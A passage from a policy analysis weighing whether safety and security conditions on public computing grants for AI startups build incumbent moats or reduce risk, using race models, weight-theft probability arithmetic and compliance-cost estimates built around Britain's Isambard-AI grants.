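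Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) raised a similar concern about a proposal by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for an American-led forum to certify AI companies. The forum would use access to frontier models and markets to encourage compliance. Axios observed that incumbents already have the staff and government contacts to comply, while startups would find it much harder.

A standard written this way might also do little for safety. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) models a supplier that must make its system open enough to inspection to qualify for a contract. The supplier meets only the minimum, because further openness would cost money and make penalties more likely. It reduces the risk of harm only as far as the expected penalties justify. In the paper's invented example, the risk is 60 percent if the supplier does nothing, 37 percent when there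 are no independent audits and customers find it hard to switch suppliers, and zero with independent audits and easier switching. If the same logic holds for public support, a condition that demands only documents could keep entrants out and still leave much of the risk in place.

Conditions on public support do not work exactly like the rules in Salop and Scheffman's model, however, because a startup can avoid them by declining the support. An incumbent gains instead when public money lowers its own costs, which happens only if the programme accepts large companies. If a programme is open only to startups, incumbents would want conditions so strict that few startups accept the help, or no programme at all.

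### What the theory predicts

If critics explain a company's support for a rule as moat-building and its opposition as a wish to avoid costs, neither position can count in the company's favour. A fair test has to compare the company's positions on rules that would improve safety about equally but impose costs on different firms.

A company that wants a moat would probably favour rules with high fixed costs, oppose exemptions for small developers, prefer licences to liability, and promote standards that resemble its own practices. It would probably defend those standards against repeal even though they cost it money, as the lobbyists who surprised Yandle did. It is also likely to resist rules while it is a challenger and request them once it becomes a leader. A company mainly concerned about safety would more readily accept duties that bind only the largest developers, including itself.

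In an August reply to critics, quoted by Kahn, Amodei said Anthropic tries "very hard" to make proposals that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training. If that is right, it is evidence against the simplest version of the moat argument, but it isn't conclusive, because an exemption based on training costs helps an entrant only until it trains a model large enough to challenge the incumbents. The policies companies have lobbied for are better evidence than how the companies or their critics describe them.

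### Why a company's gain does not show that a rule is unnecessary

A rule might prevent serious harm even if an incumbent lobbied for it purely for profit. Bootleggers profit from Sunday closing whether or not alcohol is dangerous. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman accepts much of Stigler's theory but also says that rules can improve health or safety while reducing competition. The trials that American regulators require are far easier for large drug companies to afford than for small ones. The banking reforms of 2010, which aimed to make banks safer, led many smaller banks to close.

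Kahn makes the same point about restaurants. Big chains probably find food-safety rules easier to follow than family businesses do, but the public is better off with the rules, and San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison is less reassuring for frontier AI, which has so few developers that keeping one out could noticeably reduce the choice of models.

A moat also does more damage when a government is paying to bring in new developers, so a condition that shuts them out has to prevent enough harm to justify that loss. Whether it does can't be judged from who lobbied for the condition. It depends on how dangerous a poorly secured or untested developer would be, and on whether the condition would make that developer safer.

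## The argument that support without conditions adds weak links

Defenders of safety conditions argue that one careless developer can harm people who have no dealings with it. If a thief copies a powerful model from a startup, the theft endangers the public however well OpenAI or Google guards its own models. A developer that puts everyone at risk like this is a weak link. On this view, a government that helps a startup reach the frontier without requiring security or testing is funding an additional danger.

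### Why a developer may protect its models too little

RAND, an American research organisation, calls model weights the "crown jewels" of a developer's work because they are the product of its spending on data, algorithms and computing power. A developer therefore has a reason to protect its weights, but it may protect them too little because it would bear only part of the harm from a theft. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that attackers would not profit from offering a stolen model to the public. If so, the developer could keep most of its customers while the thief used the model for cyberattacks.

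Security also takes time and money that rivals may spend on better products. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, describes this as a collective-action problem. A developer that slows down to secure its weights or restrict dangerous capabilities puts itself at a direct competitive disadvantage, while the benefit goes to society at large.

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one company's carelessness could devastate the whole industry, because a serious accident could destroy public trust in AI. It compares such an accident to the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant.

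The problem remains even if every developer means well. When several developers each decide for themselves whether a new model is safe to release, the one that most underestimates the danger will release first. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that one of them makes a bad mistake. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse.

### How much risk a sixth developer adds

Suppose five developers each have a 2 percent chance of having their model weights stolen in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that all five keep their weights is 0.98 to the fifth power, or 90.4 percent, so the chance of at least one theft is 9.6 percent. Adding a sixth developer with the same risk raises that chance to 11.4 percent, but adding one with a 20 percent risk instead raises it to 27.7 percent.

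These percentages are illustrative, and independence is a strong assumption because developers buy similar hardware and software. An attacker who finds one flaw may be able to use it against several of them. The last column of the table shows the opposite extreme, in which any attack that defeats one developer also defeats every developer with equal or worse security.

| Developers | Chance of at least one loss, independent thefts | Chance of at least one loss, fully linked thefts |
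|---|---|---|
| Five at 2% | 9.6% | 2% |
| Five at 2% and a sixth at 2% | 11.4% | 2% |
| Five at 2% and a sixth at 20% | 27.7% | 20% |

The badly secured newcomer adds about 18 percentage points in both columns. The well-secured one adds at most 1.8 points, and none if thefts are fully linked. The assumption that thefts are independent therefore matters a good deal to the claim that any new developer is dangerous, but it hardly affects the claim that a badly secured one is.

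In this example, securing the newcomer reduces the total risk more than further securing the established developers. If all five established developers halved their risk to 1 percent, the total would fall only from 27.7 to 23.9 percent. Reducing the newcomer's risk to the others' original 2 percent would cut the total to 11.4 percent. The gap also widens over five years, when the chance of at least one loss is about 45 percent with a well-secured sixth developer and 80 percent with a badly secured one.

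The number of developers is only a rough guide to how many openings an attacker has. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers whether Western countries should merge their efforts to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks at or above human level. It notes that the number of security systems that could fail rises with the number of projects, but that other openings, such as employees and buildings, increase with the projects' combined size. By that reasoning, a ten-person startup adds another security system that could fail but only a few employees an attacker could bribe.

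A single large project might also provoke earlier and more serious attacks. Forethought accepts that a single project would probably be harder to steal from, but it tentatively prefers several because it fears the power that one project would hold. It adds that the US government could provide strong security for several projects or require them to have it.

A condition reduces the risk only if it changes what the startup does. If the startup accepts the condition and improves its security, the total risk falls towards 11.4 percent. If it refuses and finds private money, the weak link remains, although the government has not paid for it. If it refuses and closes, the risk returns to 9.6 percent, but the government loses the new developer it wanted.

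### A model of the choice between safety and performance

In the theft example, each developer's security is fixed, but competition can change how much a developer spends on it. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models that choice mathematically to study how cheaper computing power affects safety.

Each developer in the model buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. With *Xp* for the computing it spends on performance and *Xs* for the computing it spends on safety, the results are:

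*p* = *B* × *Xp*^β

*s* = *A* × *Xs*^α ÷ *p*^θ

Here *p* is the system's performance and *s* is its safety. *A* and *B* measure how good the developer is at producing each, and α and β measure how fast performance and safety grow with extra computing. The most important number is θ, which measures how much harder a system is to make safe as it becomes more capable. When θ is zero, capability makes no difference to safety, and when it is negative, more capable systems are easier to make safe.

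The developers compete for a single prize. Each one's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, so a developer whose system is twice as good as its only rival's wins two times out of three. Safety, *s*, is expressed as odds: a developer with *s* = 49 avoids causing a disaster 49 times out of 50, or 98 percent of the time. In the main version of the model, the chance that nobody causes a disaster is the product of these probabilities:

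σ = *s*₁/(1 + *s*₁) × *s*₂/(1 + *s*₂) × …

This is the same multiplication as in the theft example. If a disaster happens, nobody collects the prize and every developer pays a cost *d*. With *q* for a developer's chance of winning and *r* for the price of computing, its expected payoff is:

*u* = σ*q* − (1 − σ)*d* − *r*(*Xs* + *Xp*)

An example with invented numbers shows why competition can erode safety. Two equal developers each have a 98 percent chance of avoiding a disaster. The prize is worth 1, and each would lose 0.5 in a disaster. Before subtracting computing costs, each expects to gain 0.46. One developer then moves some computing from safety to performance, which raises its chance of winning from 50 to 55 percent and lowers its own chance of avoiding a disaster to 95 percent. This raises its expected gain to 0.48. When the other developer does the same, their odds of winning are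 even again, but each expects to gain only 0.40, and the chance of a disaster has risen from 4 to almost 10 percent.

Cheaper computing does not necessarily correct this. Jensen and colleagues find that if developers are identical, a lower price raises safety only when θ is less than α/β. This is because doubling both kinds of computing multiplies a developer's safety by 2^(α − θβ). With α and β both at 0.5, that is a 19 percent gain when θ is 0.5 and a 16 percent loss when θ is 1.5, because the extra performance then creates more danger than the extra safety work removes.

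### When helping the trailing developer lowers safety

Public support for entrants usually goes to a company that is behind. To study this, Jensen and colleagues compared two developers, one twice as good as the other at turning computing into performance, and let one or both buy computing at half price.

When θ is high, both developers are reluctant to spend on safety. Helping the trailing developer makes the race closer, which puts more pressure on the leader to cut corners, and the trailing developer still has strong reasons to cut them too. Helping the leader is better for safety because the leader can then worry less about being overtaken. At the highest values of θ, giving no subsidy is safer than giving any of the subsidies tested, so supporting the trailing developer lowers safety.

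When θ is low, the ranking reverses, and helping the trailing developer is better than helping the leader. Neither developer has to give up much safety to compete, and the main danger is that a growing gap will push the weaker one into taking risks. Jensen and colleagues suggest that the trade-off might be small for self-driving cars, since few people would buy one that was capable but unsafe. They think a significant trade-off is probably more likely for advanced AI.

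These results depend on which developers can cause a disaster. In a second version of the model, only the winner can, and helping the leader is then safer in nearly all cases. The exception is when safety rises at least in proportion to performance. The main version suits theft better, because a thief can take weights from any developer, while the second suits an accident that only the most capable system could cause.

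A very large subsidy, by contrast, can make one developer's computing so cheap that its rivals can hardly compete, which lets it spend freely on safety. The chance of a safe outcome then approaches certainty, provided that the developer cares only about winning and not about reaching advanced AI sooner. This offers little to a government that wants developer diversity, because the subsidy achieves safety by creating a near-monopoly. A smaller subsidy to the same developer can make a safe outcome less likely.

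Subsidising the more cautious developer is not a reliable solution either. A developer that fears disaster more than its rival does will not cut safety much if it falls behind, but the rival may cut safety a great deal if it is the one behind. Under many assumptions, subsidising the *less* cautious developer is therefore safer. Helping the cautious one is reliably better only in a narrower case, when both its rival thinks safety takes almost no effort and only the winner can cause a disaster.

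In a blog post, *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, Jensen suspects that this odd result arises because, in the model, a developer can cause a disaster without winning and a trailing developer never gives up. In an older model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, only the leader can cause a disaster, and a developer that is sure to lose drops out. The result is still a useful warning for a fund that picks founders who seem responsible and then asks nothing more of them, because its choice of company also affects that company's competitors.

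Developers in the model cannot enter the competition or fully leave it, so the model cannot measure barriers to entry. Jensen and colleagues warn that it is likely to poorly represent cases where a company might prefer to stay out. The model leaves out, for example, a startup that would abandon its plans when faced with a $500,000 security bill, so the results neither confirm nor refute the critics' main fear.

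Two lesser limitations also call for caution. The researchers solved the model on a computer for many combinations of numbers and do not present their results as mathematical proofs. A subsidy in the model lowers the price of every unit of computing, whereas Britain's Sovereign AI fund gives startups a fixed number of GPU-hours.

### Subsidies tied to certified safety

Jensen and colleagues ended their 2023 paper by suggesting research on contracts in which a developer commits to a level of safety in return for cheaper computing. Their follow-up, *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, compares a subsidy that developers can spend as they like with three kinds of intervention.

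One alternative to the untied subsidy is a subsidy for safety research only. A second subsidizes all of a developer's spending, but only if an outside auditor examines its plans and certifies that they meet a minimum level of safety. A third penalizes developers that fall below the minimum. Roughly speaking, all three promote safety better than the untied subsidy. The certified subsidy and the penalty can be "significantly more effective" than the safety-only subsidy, both in what they cost and in how much they improve safety.

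The certified subsidy depends on how safe a developer will be after it receives the money, so it avoids the problem with picking careful companies. A cautious startup cannot qualify on its reputation and then use the added computing power to race. A less cautious rival can also qualify by meeting the standard, which gives it an alternative to a riskier strategy.

Developers might welcome such an arrangement. In the invented example above, both would be better off if neither cut its safety spending, but each gains by cutting if the other doesn't. A condition or penalty that removes this gain lets both maintain their safety spending. This gives companies a reason to support safety rules that is unrelated to keeping competitors out.

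The follow-up is the most direct theoretical support for attaching safety conditions to public computing, but it is hard to check. Jensen offers the full paper only on request, and Emery-Xu's list of publications, which runs to 2025, does not include it. Jensen is more cautious in a summary of the original model, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, calling discounts for developers who pass a safety audit "probably much better" than simply changing prices.

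The result also applies only to demanding conditions, where an auditor has to judge from a spending plan how safe the finished system will be and refuse the subsidy if it would not be safe enough. President Biden's 2025 order on federal land would not qualify, because it set no standard for models to reach. A condition that requires only documents would not qualify either.

A poorly placed condition could reduce safety. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a company that builds a general-purpose model and others that adapt it for particular uses. If the regulator sets a weak safety minimum for the adapters alone, the original developer can spend less on safety because the adapters will have to make up the difference. In one numerical example with three adapters, two of the finished products were less safe than with no rule. Minimum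 standards for both the original developer and the adapters avoided this.

Many of the startups that governments support are adapters of this kind, but a condition that applies to only a few of them would hardly change how much a large American developer spends on safety. The danger Laufer and colleagues describe is greater when a mandate covers a whole industry.

### What happens when the number of developers changes

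Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, modelled firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In their model, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the industry as a whole towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe.

A subsidy has a different effect because it adds resources as well as a competitor. In the same model, extra resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the risk depends on the number of firms. When there are few firms, the money can improve safety by letting them spend on both goals. Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026) that governments might combine policies "to limit the number of competitors and then offer support", which is almost the opposite of using support to create new competitors.

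The same researchers do think a publicly sponsored project that puts safety before speed could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more careful. A startup under strict safety conditions would resemble such a project in some ways, but its private investors would presumably still want it to win.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) calculates how the risk in a similar race changes with the number of developers. It starts from a scenario in which three racing developers face a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The chance falls to 53 percent with two developers and rises to 81 percent with four or five. These results show how strongly the number of developers could matter if the starting scenario were right, but they are not forecasts.

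In those calculations, adding developers increases the total danger only because they race faster. If all developers devoted the same share of computing to research, the total danger would be the same for three as for five. Gan also tried giving each developer its own fixed amount of danger, which is closer to the weak-link argument. Developers then sometimes slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises with each added developer, from one to five.

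In this model, requiring every developer to devote 25 percent of its computing to safety, up from 5 percent, lowers the risk from 75 to 53.6 percent. The risk would fall further if the developers did not respond by racing harder. Restraint by a single developer lowers the risk much less than a rule for all of them.

This last result suggests that the weak-link argument supports security conditions on public funding more strongly than limits on the pace of development. If a government asks one subsidised startup to slow down, the startup's rivals can continue at full speed. But if it asks the startup to secure its model weights, the risk of theft from that startup falls whatever the rivals do.

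Both Bueno de Mesquita et al. and Gan take the number of firms as given when they calculate its effects, so they do not show whether a safety condition would change that number. Gan also assumes that all developers are identical. OpenAI might rush to stay ahead of a startup that has nearly caught up, but it has little reason to rush because of one that is years behind.

### Whether a lagging model is worth stealing

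The theft example counts every loss equally, although a thief would gain much more from some models than from others. Banerjee assumes that only countries racing to build AGI would buy stolen frontier weights. Such a buyer would want one of the best models, and few young companies have one.

A thief also gains little by stealing a general-purpose model that is no better than one anybody can download for free. *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?*, in Fast Company Middle East, reports that the Chinese company Moonshot AI published the full weights of its Kimi K3 model in mid-2026.

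This objection can change the result a good deal. In the theft example, the five established developers together lose one model every ten years on average, and the badly secured newcomer loses one every five years. If all thefts did equal harm, adding the newcomer would triple the expected damage. If stealing its model did only a tenth as much harm as stealing a leading one, adding it would raise the expected damage by a fifth.

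However, a government that funds entrants hopes some of them will reach the frontier, and the objection becomes weaker as they approach it. If a company built its systems with little thought for security, rebuilding them may be slow just as its weights become valuable. Some models are also dangerous without being generally capable. A small model trained to design microbes could be worth stealing even if a second-rate chatbot is not.

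### Openly released weights

Some developers publish their weights so that anyone can use and adapt the model. Requiring them to protect those weights after release would be pointless. Requiring protection before release has limited use, since it can stop a thief from taking an unfinished version or one that the developer later decides not to publish.

Testing before release matters more for developers who release open weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), developers have no practical way to withdraw open weights if someone later discovers a fault or a dangerous capability. A company that sells access through its own servers can switch the model off. Open release also has a safety benefit, because many more people can look for flaws. Developers can offer repaired versions, but malicious users can keep the old one.

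The danger a model adds depends on what it lets people do that they couldn't already do with other tools, such as an internet search or an existing open model. A startup that publishes a model much less capable than the best available one adds little danger, however carelessly it stores the files. But if the model gives useful help with a biological weapon that no other public model gives, good security at the startup's offices won't reduce the danger once the model is online.

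Gan gives another reason not to treat openness as merely poor security. If every developer published its research findings immediately, none could get ahead, and they would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In practice, developers publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish. Gan's result also covers only research findings, so it does not show that publishing a finished model would slow anyone down.

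### Whether a new developer reduces shared failure

The weak-link argument applies to harms that happen if any one developer fails. An additional developer helps protect against other harms, such as a complete loss of service, that happen only if every available supplier fails.

Suppose a hospital's AI supplier is down 5 percent of the time. With a second supplier that fails just as often but independently, the hospital has no service only 0.25 percent of the time. If about half of each supplier's failures come from a flaw they share, that rises about tenfold, to about 2.6 percent, which is still better than relying on one supplier.

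The same startup can therefore make outages less harmful and theft more likely. A hospital can switch to another model during an outage, but switching suppliers does not undo a theft, so a government cannot compare the two harms just by counting failures. A well-secured startup offers the same backup as a badly secured one, so the government can get the protection against outages without accepting the higher risk of theft. However, fewer startups may take part if security is required.

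Even developers that train their own models can share flaws. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines seven conditions under which many safety techniques might fail, and warns that techniques with the same weaknesses could all fail together. A startup that relies on the incumbents' techniques may therefore offer little protection against shared failure, and its weights would be another target for thieves.

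## Whether the support is worth more than the conditions cost

A startup's net support from a conditional grant is the value of the grant minus what the startup spends on meeting the conditions. If a government gives a startup computing time worth $1 million and the safety conditions cost $200,000 to meet, the net support is $800,000. If the conditions cost $1.2 million, the startup should turn the grant down.

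### What a conditional grant replaces

People disagree about whether conditions keep developers out partly because they compare the grant with different alternatives. The table shows three invented startups that could each receive $1 million. Their costs of meeting the conditions differ because, for example, one already protects its models well and another would have to start from nothing.

| Cost of meeting the requirement | No programme | Grant without conditions | Grant with conditions | Mandate and no grant |
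|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | 0 | +$1 million | +$800,000 | −$200,000 |
| $600,000 | 0 | +$1 million | +$400,000 | −$600,000 |
| $1.2 million | 0 | +$1 million | 0 (declines) | −$1.2 million, or leaves the market |

The conditional grant leaves two of the three startups better off than they would be with no programme, and the third, which faces the $1.2 million bill, can turn the grant down. The same grant without conditions would help all three, and the two that accept the conditional grant would keep $2 million between them instead of $1.2 million. However, the government still has the $1 million that the third startup turned down, and can offer it to another applicant.

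The right comparison depends on what the government would otherwise do. If ministers would sooner cancel a programme than fund developers with poor security, critics should compare conditional support with no support. Britain's Sovereign AI fund, however, already provides computing time and requires little beyond obeying the law, so adding safety conditions would reduce the net support for every recipient that does not already meet them.

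A startup that turns down a grant loses only the grant, at least directly, but a developer can't turn down a mandate. Under the June 2025 draft of New York's RAISE Act, fines started at 5 percent of a developer's computing costs and rose to 15 percent for repeat violations. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, estimated these fines at $5 million to $15 million per firm. The state has since capped penalties at $1 million per violation, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

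A startup that declines support may also fall behind startups that accept it. Sovereign AI tells applicants that the ability to train models and run experiments quickly "can determine whether a company leads or falls behind". Suppose three equal startups compete for one market, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their combined performance, as in the model by Jensen and colleagues. Each starts with a 33 percent chance. If two accept grants that make their systems 40 percent better and the third declines, the third's chance falls to 26 percent. It would have stayed at 33 percent if nobody had received a grant, or if all three had received one without conditions.

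This loss is large only if the startup's main rivals take part in the same programme. A British company that competes mostly with OpenAI and Google would be in much the same position if it refused the grants, because neither of them receives any.

A developer's freedom to refuse the conditions also depends on having an alternative. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that governments make access to the latest AI chips conditional on joining an oversight scheme, so that only participating developers could train potentially risky frontier systems. A developer could not refuse and keep training such systems, so the condition would work as a mandate. A startup that turns down time on a British supercomputer can rent processors commercially, although this became harder in early 2026. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reported that capacity for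 rental at short notice had sold out for every type of processor.

### What safety work costs a developer

O'Keefe and Frazier divide compliance costs into administrative costs, such as paperwork, and substantive ones, such as re-engineering a product to meet a standard. A firm also gives up what the people and money it devotes to compliance would have earned in their most productive use. This opportunity cost is harder to observe than compliance costs, and it may end up larger because lost growth compounds.

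Paperwork is the easiest cost to estimate, but even those estimates are unreliable. Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, used leading language models to estimate how many hours a frontier company would need to comply with the draft RAISE Act. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is $107,000 to $281,000 in the first year and $28,000 to $160,000 a year afterwards. In a ten-person startup, the first year's work would take up 5 to 14 percent of the staff's total working time.

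The draft would not have covered a ten-person startup, since it applied only to models that cost at least $100 million to train. It also required much more than documents, including testing procedures and regular outside audits. New York later brought the act closer to California's law, which focuses on transparency, so complying with the final version probably takes fewer hours.

Language models are an odd source for such figures, and an earlier test of the method gave mixed results. In AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, Claude and Grok estimated that complying with a California rule on risk assessments would take 400 to 580 hours in the first year, while the official estimate was 120. ChatGPT's range of 90 to 250 hours included the official figure. Early estimates of compliance costs can also be too high. O'Keefe and Frazier mention the Obama administration's Clean Power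 Plan, which cost much less to comply with than officials first expected, largely because renewable energy kept getting cheaper.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its documentation and copyright duties apply widely. Its safety and security chapter is more demanding, but according to interface, a European think tank, it applies only to models with "systemic risk", and the drafters expected it to cover 5 to 15 providers at any time. A startup well behind the frontier would therefore mostly have to describe its model and adopt a copyright policy. It would still face some legal risk, because following the code does not guarantee that a court will find its use of copyrighted material lawful.

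An older estimate suggests that European compliance is cheap relative to the cost of a model. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023), written before the code existed, estimated the cost of the heaviest set of duties then under discussion. For models trained with 10^24 to 10^26 computing operations, it put compliance at between 0.07 and 1.34 percent of the total investment in the model. The Future Society, a nonprofit, was not a neutral party, since it called these costs negligible and recommended stricter rules. If most of the cost is fixed, the higher percentages apply to the cheaper models.

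An engineer can test a model for dangerous capabilities in an afternoon by running a set of stored questions through it. A human uplift trial is slower, because researchers have to recruit people and measure how well they carry out a difficult or dangerous task with the model's help. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that large studies of this kind can take months to plan, run and analyse, while models improve from week to week.

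Waiting for a study may cost a startup more than the study itself. The ten-person company in the earlier example spent $2.5 million a year, or about $208,000 a month. If a three-month study held up its only product, the company would spend $625,000 while it waited. Its engineers could work on the next version during that time, so the loss would be smaller than that.

Even the largest developers cannot test everything. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), by researchers at Google DeepMind, acknowledges that testing a dangerous task from start to finish may be too expensive or unethical, and that developers cannot run evaluations constantly. Developers therefore leave a safety buffer, measured in extra computing or in months. A model passes if its results show that it is at least that far from the dangerous threshold. A condition requiring a startup to run a full human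 trial before every release would be stricter than this.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes a cheaper substitute, which uses the results of human studies on older models to predict the uplift from a new one:

*U* ≈ *β*₁ × *BM*₁ + *β*₂ × *BM*₂ + …

*U* is the uplift, or how much the model improves people's performance at a harmful task. Each *BM* is the model's score on a public benchmark, and each *β* is how much uplift tends to change with that score. If the *β* for a biology benchmark were 0.4, a model that scored ten points higher than its predecessor would have a predicted uplift four points higher. Researchers would need a different formula for each danger, since the scores that predict help with biological weapons may not predict help with hacking.

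A startup could then run the benchmarks and skip the human study, unless the prediction was worryingly high. But the formula depends on new models resembling old ones, so it would be least reliable for startups with very unusual designs. A government seeking developer diversity most wants to fund those startups.

The cost of protecting model weights depends mainly on who is trying to steal them. RAND distinguishes five levels of security, from one that can keep out amateurs to one that could withstand a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Basic security includes strong logins, prompt software updates and limits on who can copy files. Defence against a state also involves physical measures. O'Keefe and Frazier mention restrictions on hardware and protection for key personnel, which AI agents could not take over even if they automated much of the other work.

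Demanding standards can also raise the price of ordinary materials. In nuclear power plants, the premium for meeting quality-assurance rules makes up an estimated 23 percent of the cost of concrete and 41 percent of the cost of steel. If a government accepted only specially certified servers, AI developers might pay a similar premium. A ten-person company could manage basic security, but requiring it to defend itself against a foreign intelligence service would in effect deny it the support.

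A condition reduces net support only by the amount it adds to what the developer would have spent anyway. The coding company Cosine sells to defence and other regulated customers and can run its models entirely on customers' own machines, according to the UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. Buyers like these already ask hard questions about security, so a basic security condition might cost Cosine very little. For a startup that sells a consumer app, nearly all the spending needed to meet the same condition could be extra.

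Compliance may even save money. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that documenting how a developer manages risk can both make AI safer and reduce the developer's costs. One reason is that good records could help a developer defend itself against a negligence claim, because American courts judge negligence by what would have been reasonable, which may be more than most companies do. But a startup has to pay for the records now, and it gets this legal benefit only if it lasts long enough to be sued.

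### How the costs compare with training a model

These sums are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model. O'Keefe and Frazier put the cost of a training run of 10^26 operations, a threshold used in several laws and proposals, at roughly $100 million in 2023. *SB 53 FAQs*, a guide to California's law, reports estimates in the high tens of millions of dollars for a run of that size.

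Renting the processors would now cost more than either estimate. Nvidia's H100, a common AI processor, can perform about 10^15 operations a second, and a large training run typically achieves around 40 percent of that. At that rate, the run would take about 69 million GPU-hours and cost $174 million at $2.50 an hour. A developer that owns its machines or uses less precise arithmetic would pay less, while the newest frontier models probably need more computing. Rinehart's highest first-year figure, $281,000, is less than 0.2 percent of $174 million. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* also concludes that compliance would be a small fraction of the cost of frontier development.

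Startups given public computing time operate on a much smaller scale. The largest grant in Britain's open access call, 1.4 million GPU-hours, would cover 2 percent of such a run. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, that grant is worth $3.5 million, and the same $281,000 is 8 percent of it. Some developers get close to the frontier on a small budget. At the same hourly rate, the $6 million that Abiri gives as the training cost of DeepSeek's January 2025 model would rent 2.4 million GPU-hours, so the largest British grant could cover more than half of a similar run.

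### A worked example from Britain

The *AI open access call*, which closed in July 2026, offered between 50,000 and 1.4 million GPU-hours per project on the Isambard-AI supercomputer, from a total of about 8 million. At an assumed price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, the smallest grant is worth $125,000 and the largest $3.5 million.

Suppose that meeting a security condition costs either $102,000 or $594,000. Both figures come from American defence contracting and stand in for the cost of an AI condition, which could be higher or lower. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, a startup would break even with a grant of 40,800 GPU-hours at the lower cost, or 237,600 at the higher.

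| Grant | Value at $2.50 an hour | Net support if the condition costs $102,000 | Net support if it costs $594,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 GPU-hours | $50,000 | −$52,000 | −$544,000 |
| 50,000 GPU-hours | $125,000 | +$23,000 | −$469,000 |
| 500,000 GPU-hours | $1.25 million | +$1,148,000 | +$656,000 |
| 1.4 million GPU-hours | $3.5 million | +$3,398,000 | +$2,906,000 |

Every grant in the call is worth more than the cheaper condition costs, though the smallest is worth only slightly more. The more expensive condition costs more than any grant below 237,600 GPU-hours is worth, but only 17 percent of the value of the largest. The 20,000 hours available through the quicker Rapid Access route are worth less than either condition costs. *UK backs Cosine with GPU hours for sovereign AI push* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Cosine received 500,000 GPU-hours. That award is in the middle of the range,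 and Cosine would keep more than half its value after paying for the more expensive condition.

The assumed price is now a little low. SemiAnalysis found that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed rentals was at $2.74 in mid-October and the median advertised price was $3.53. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports that another measure had reached $2.95 by 28 November. These prices are a reasonable guide for Isambard-AI because it uses Nvidia's GH200, which belongs to the same generation of processors as the H100.

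At $2.95 an hour, the break-even points fall to about 34,600 and 201,400 GPU-hours, and the largest grant is worth $4.13 million. The Rapid Access grant is still below both break-even points, since it is worth $70,600 even at the advertised price of $3.53 an hour.

The computing may be worth more or less to a startup than its market price. A company that would not have paid the market price for 500,000 GPU-hours values them at less than that. The grant is also less valuable because UKRI can pause access when urgent national projects need the machine and limits how quickly a project may use its hours. But a startup that cannot find processors to rent at any price may value the grant at more than the market price.

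The startup also needs cash to pay an auditor, because the call provides GPU-hours but no money. Under the 70 percent cap in the subsidy rules, a small firm with the smallest grant has to spend at least $53,600 of its own on a research project. A condition costing $102,000 would nearly triple the cash it needs. With the largest grant, the firm already has to find $1.5 million, so the same condition would add only 7 percent.

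How much the condition adds to a firm's costs depends largely on whether officials count security work as a project cost. Under the call, firms can count software development and AI training for staff. If security work also counted, the $102,000 spent on it would more than cover the small firm's required share, and the condition would require much less extra cash. For experimental development, where the cap is 45 percent, a firm with the smallest grant must spend about $153,000 of its own money anyway, so the security work could fit entirely within its share.

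The calculation also assumes that the startup pays once. A project in the call lasts 6 or 12 months, but the weights still need protection after it ends. If the cheaper condition cost $102,000 in the first year and $30,000 in each of the next two, the total would be $162,000, more than the smallest grant. The startup could avoid the later payments by deleting the model or publishing its weights, unless the grant terms forbade that. A government that wants the protection to last would have to specify how long, and applicants would have to include the cost of the extra years when deciding whether to accept.

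### More applicants than computing time

Britain has many more willing startups than it can supply with computing time. The 200 or so requests to Sovereign AI totaled 67 million GPU-hours, or about 335,000 each. At $2.50 an hour, the average request is worth about $840,000, which is more than either condition costs. Some startups must have asked for much less than the average, and for them the more expensive condition could still have cost more than the grant was worth.

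These figures show demand for free computing time with hardly any safety conditions attached. Some applicants may also have asked for more than they needed, since asking was free, and others may not have qualified. According to the UK government, six startups had won computing time by April 2026 and about 30 more were in talks.

The shortage of computing time changes the effect of a condition. Digital Watch's *UK opens supercomputing access to boost AI startups* values the computing time for startups at about £20 million a year. That would buy about 10 million GPU-hours, enough for 30 average requests, assuming $1.30 to the pound. The later doubling would raise the number of requests to about 60, but startups have presumably continued to apply.

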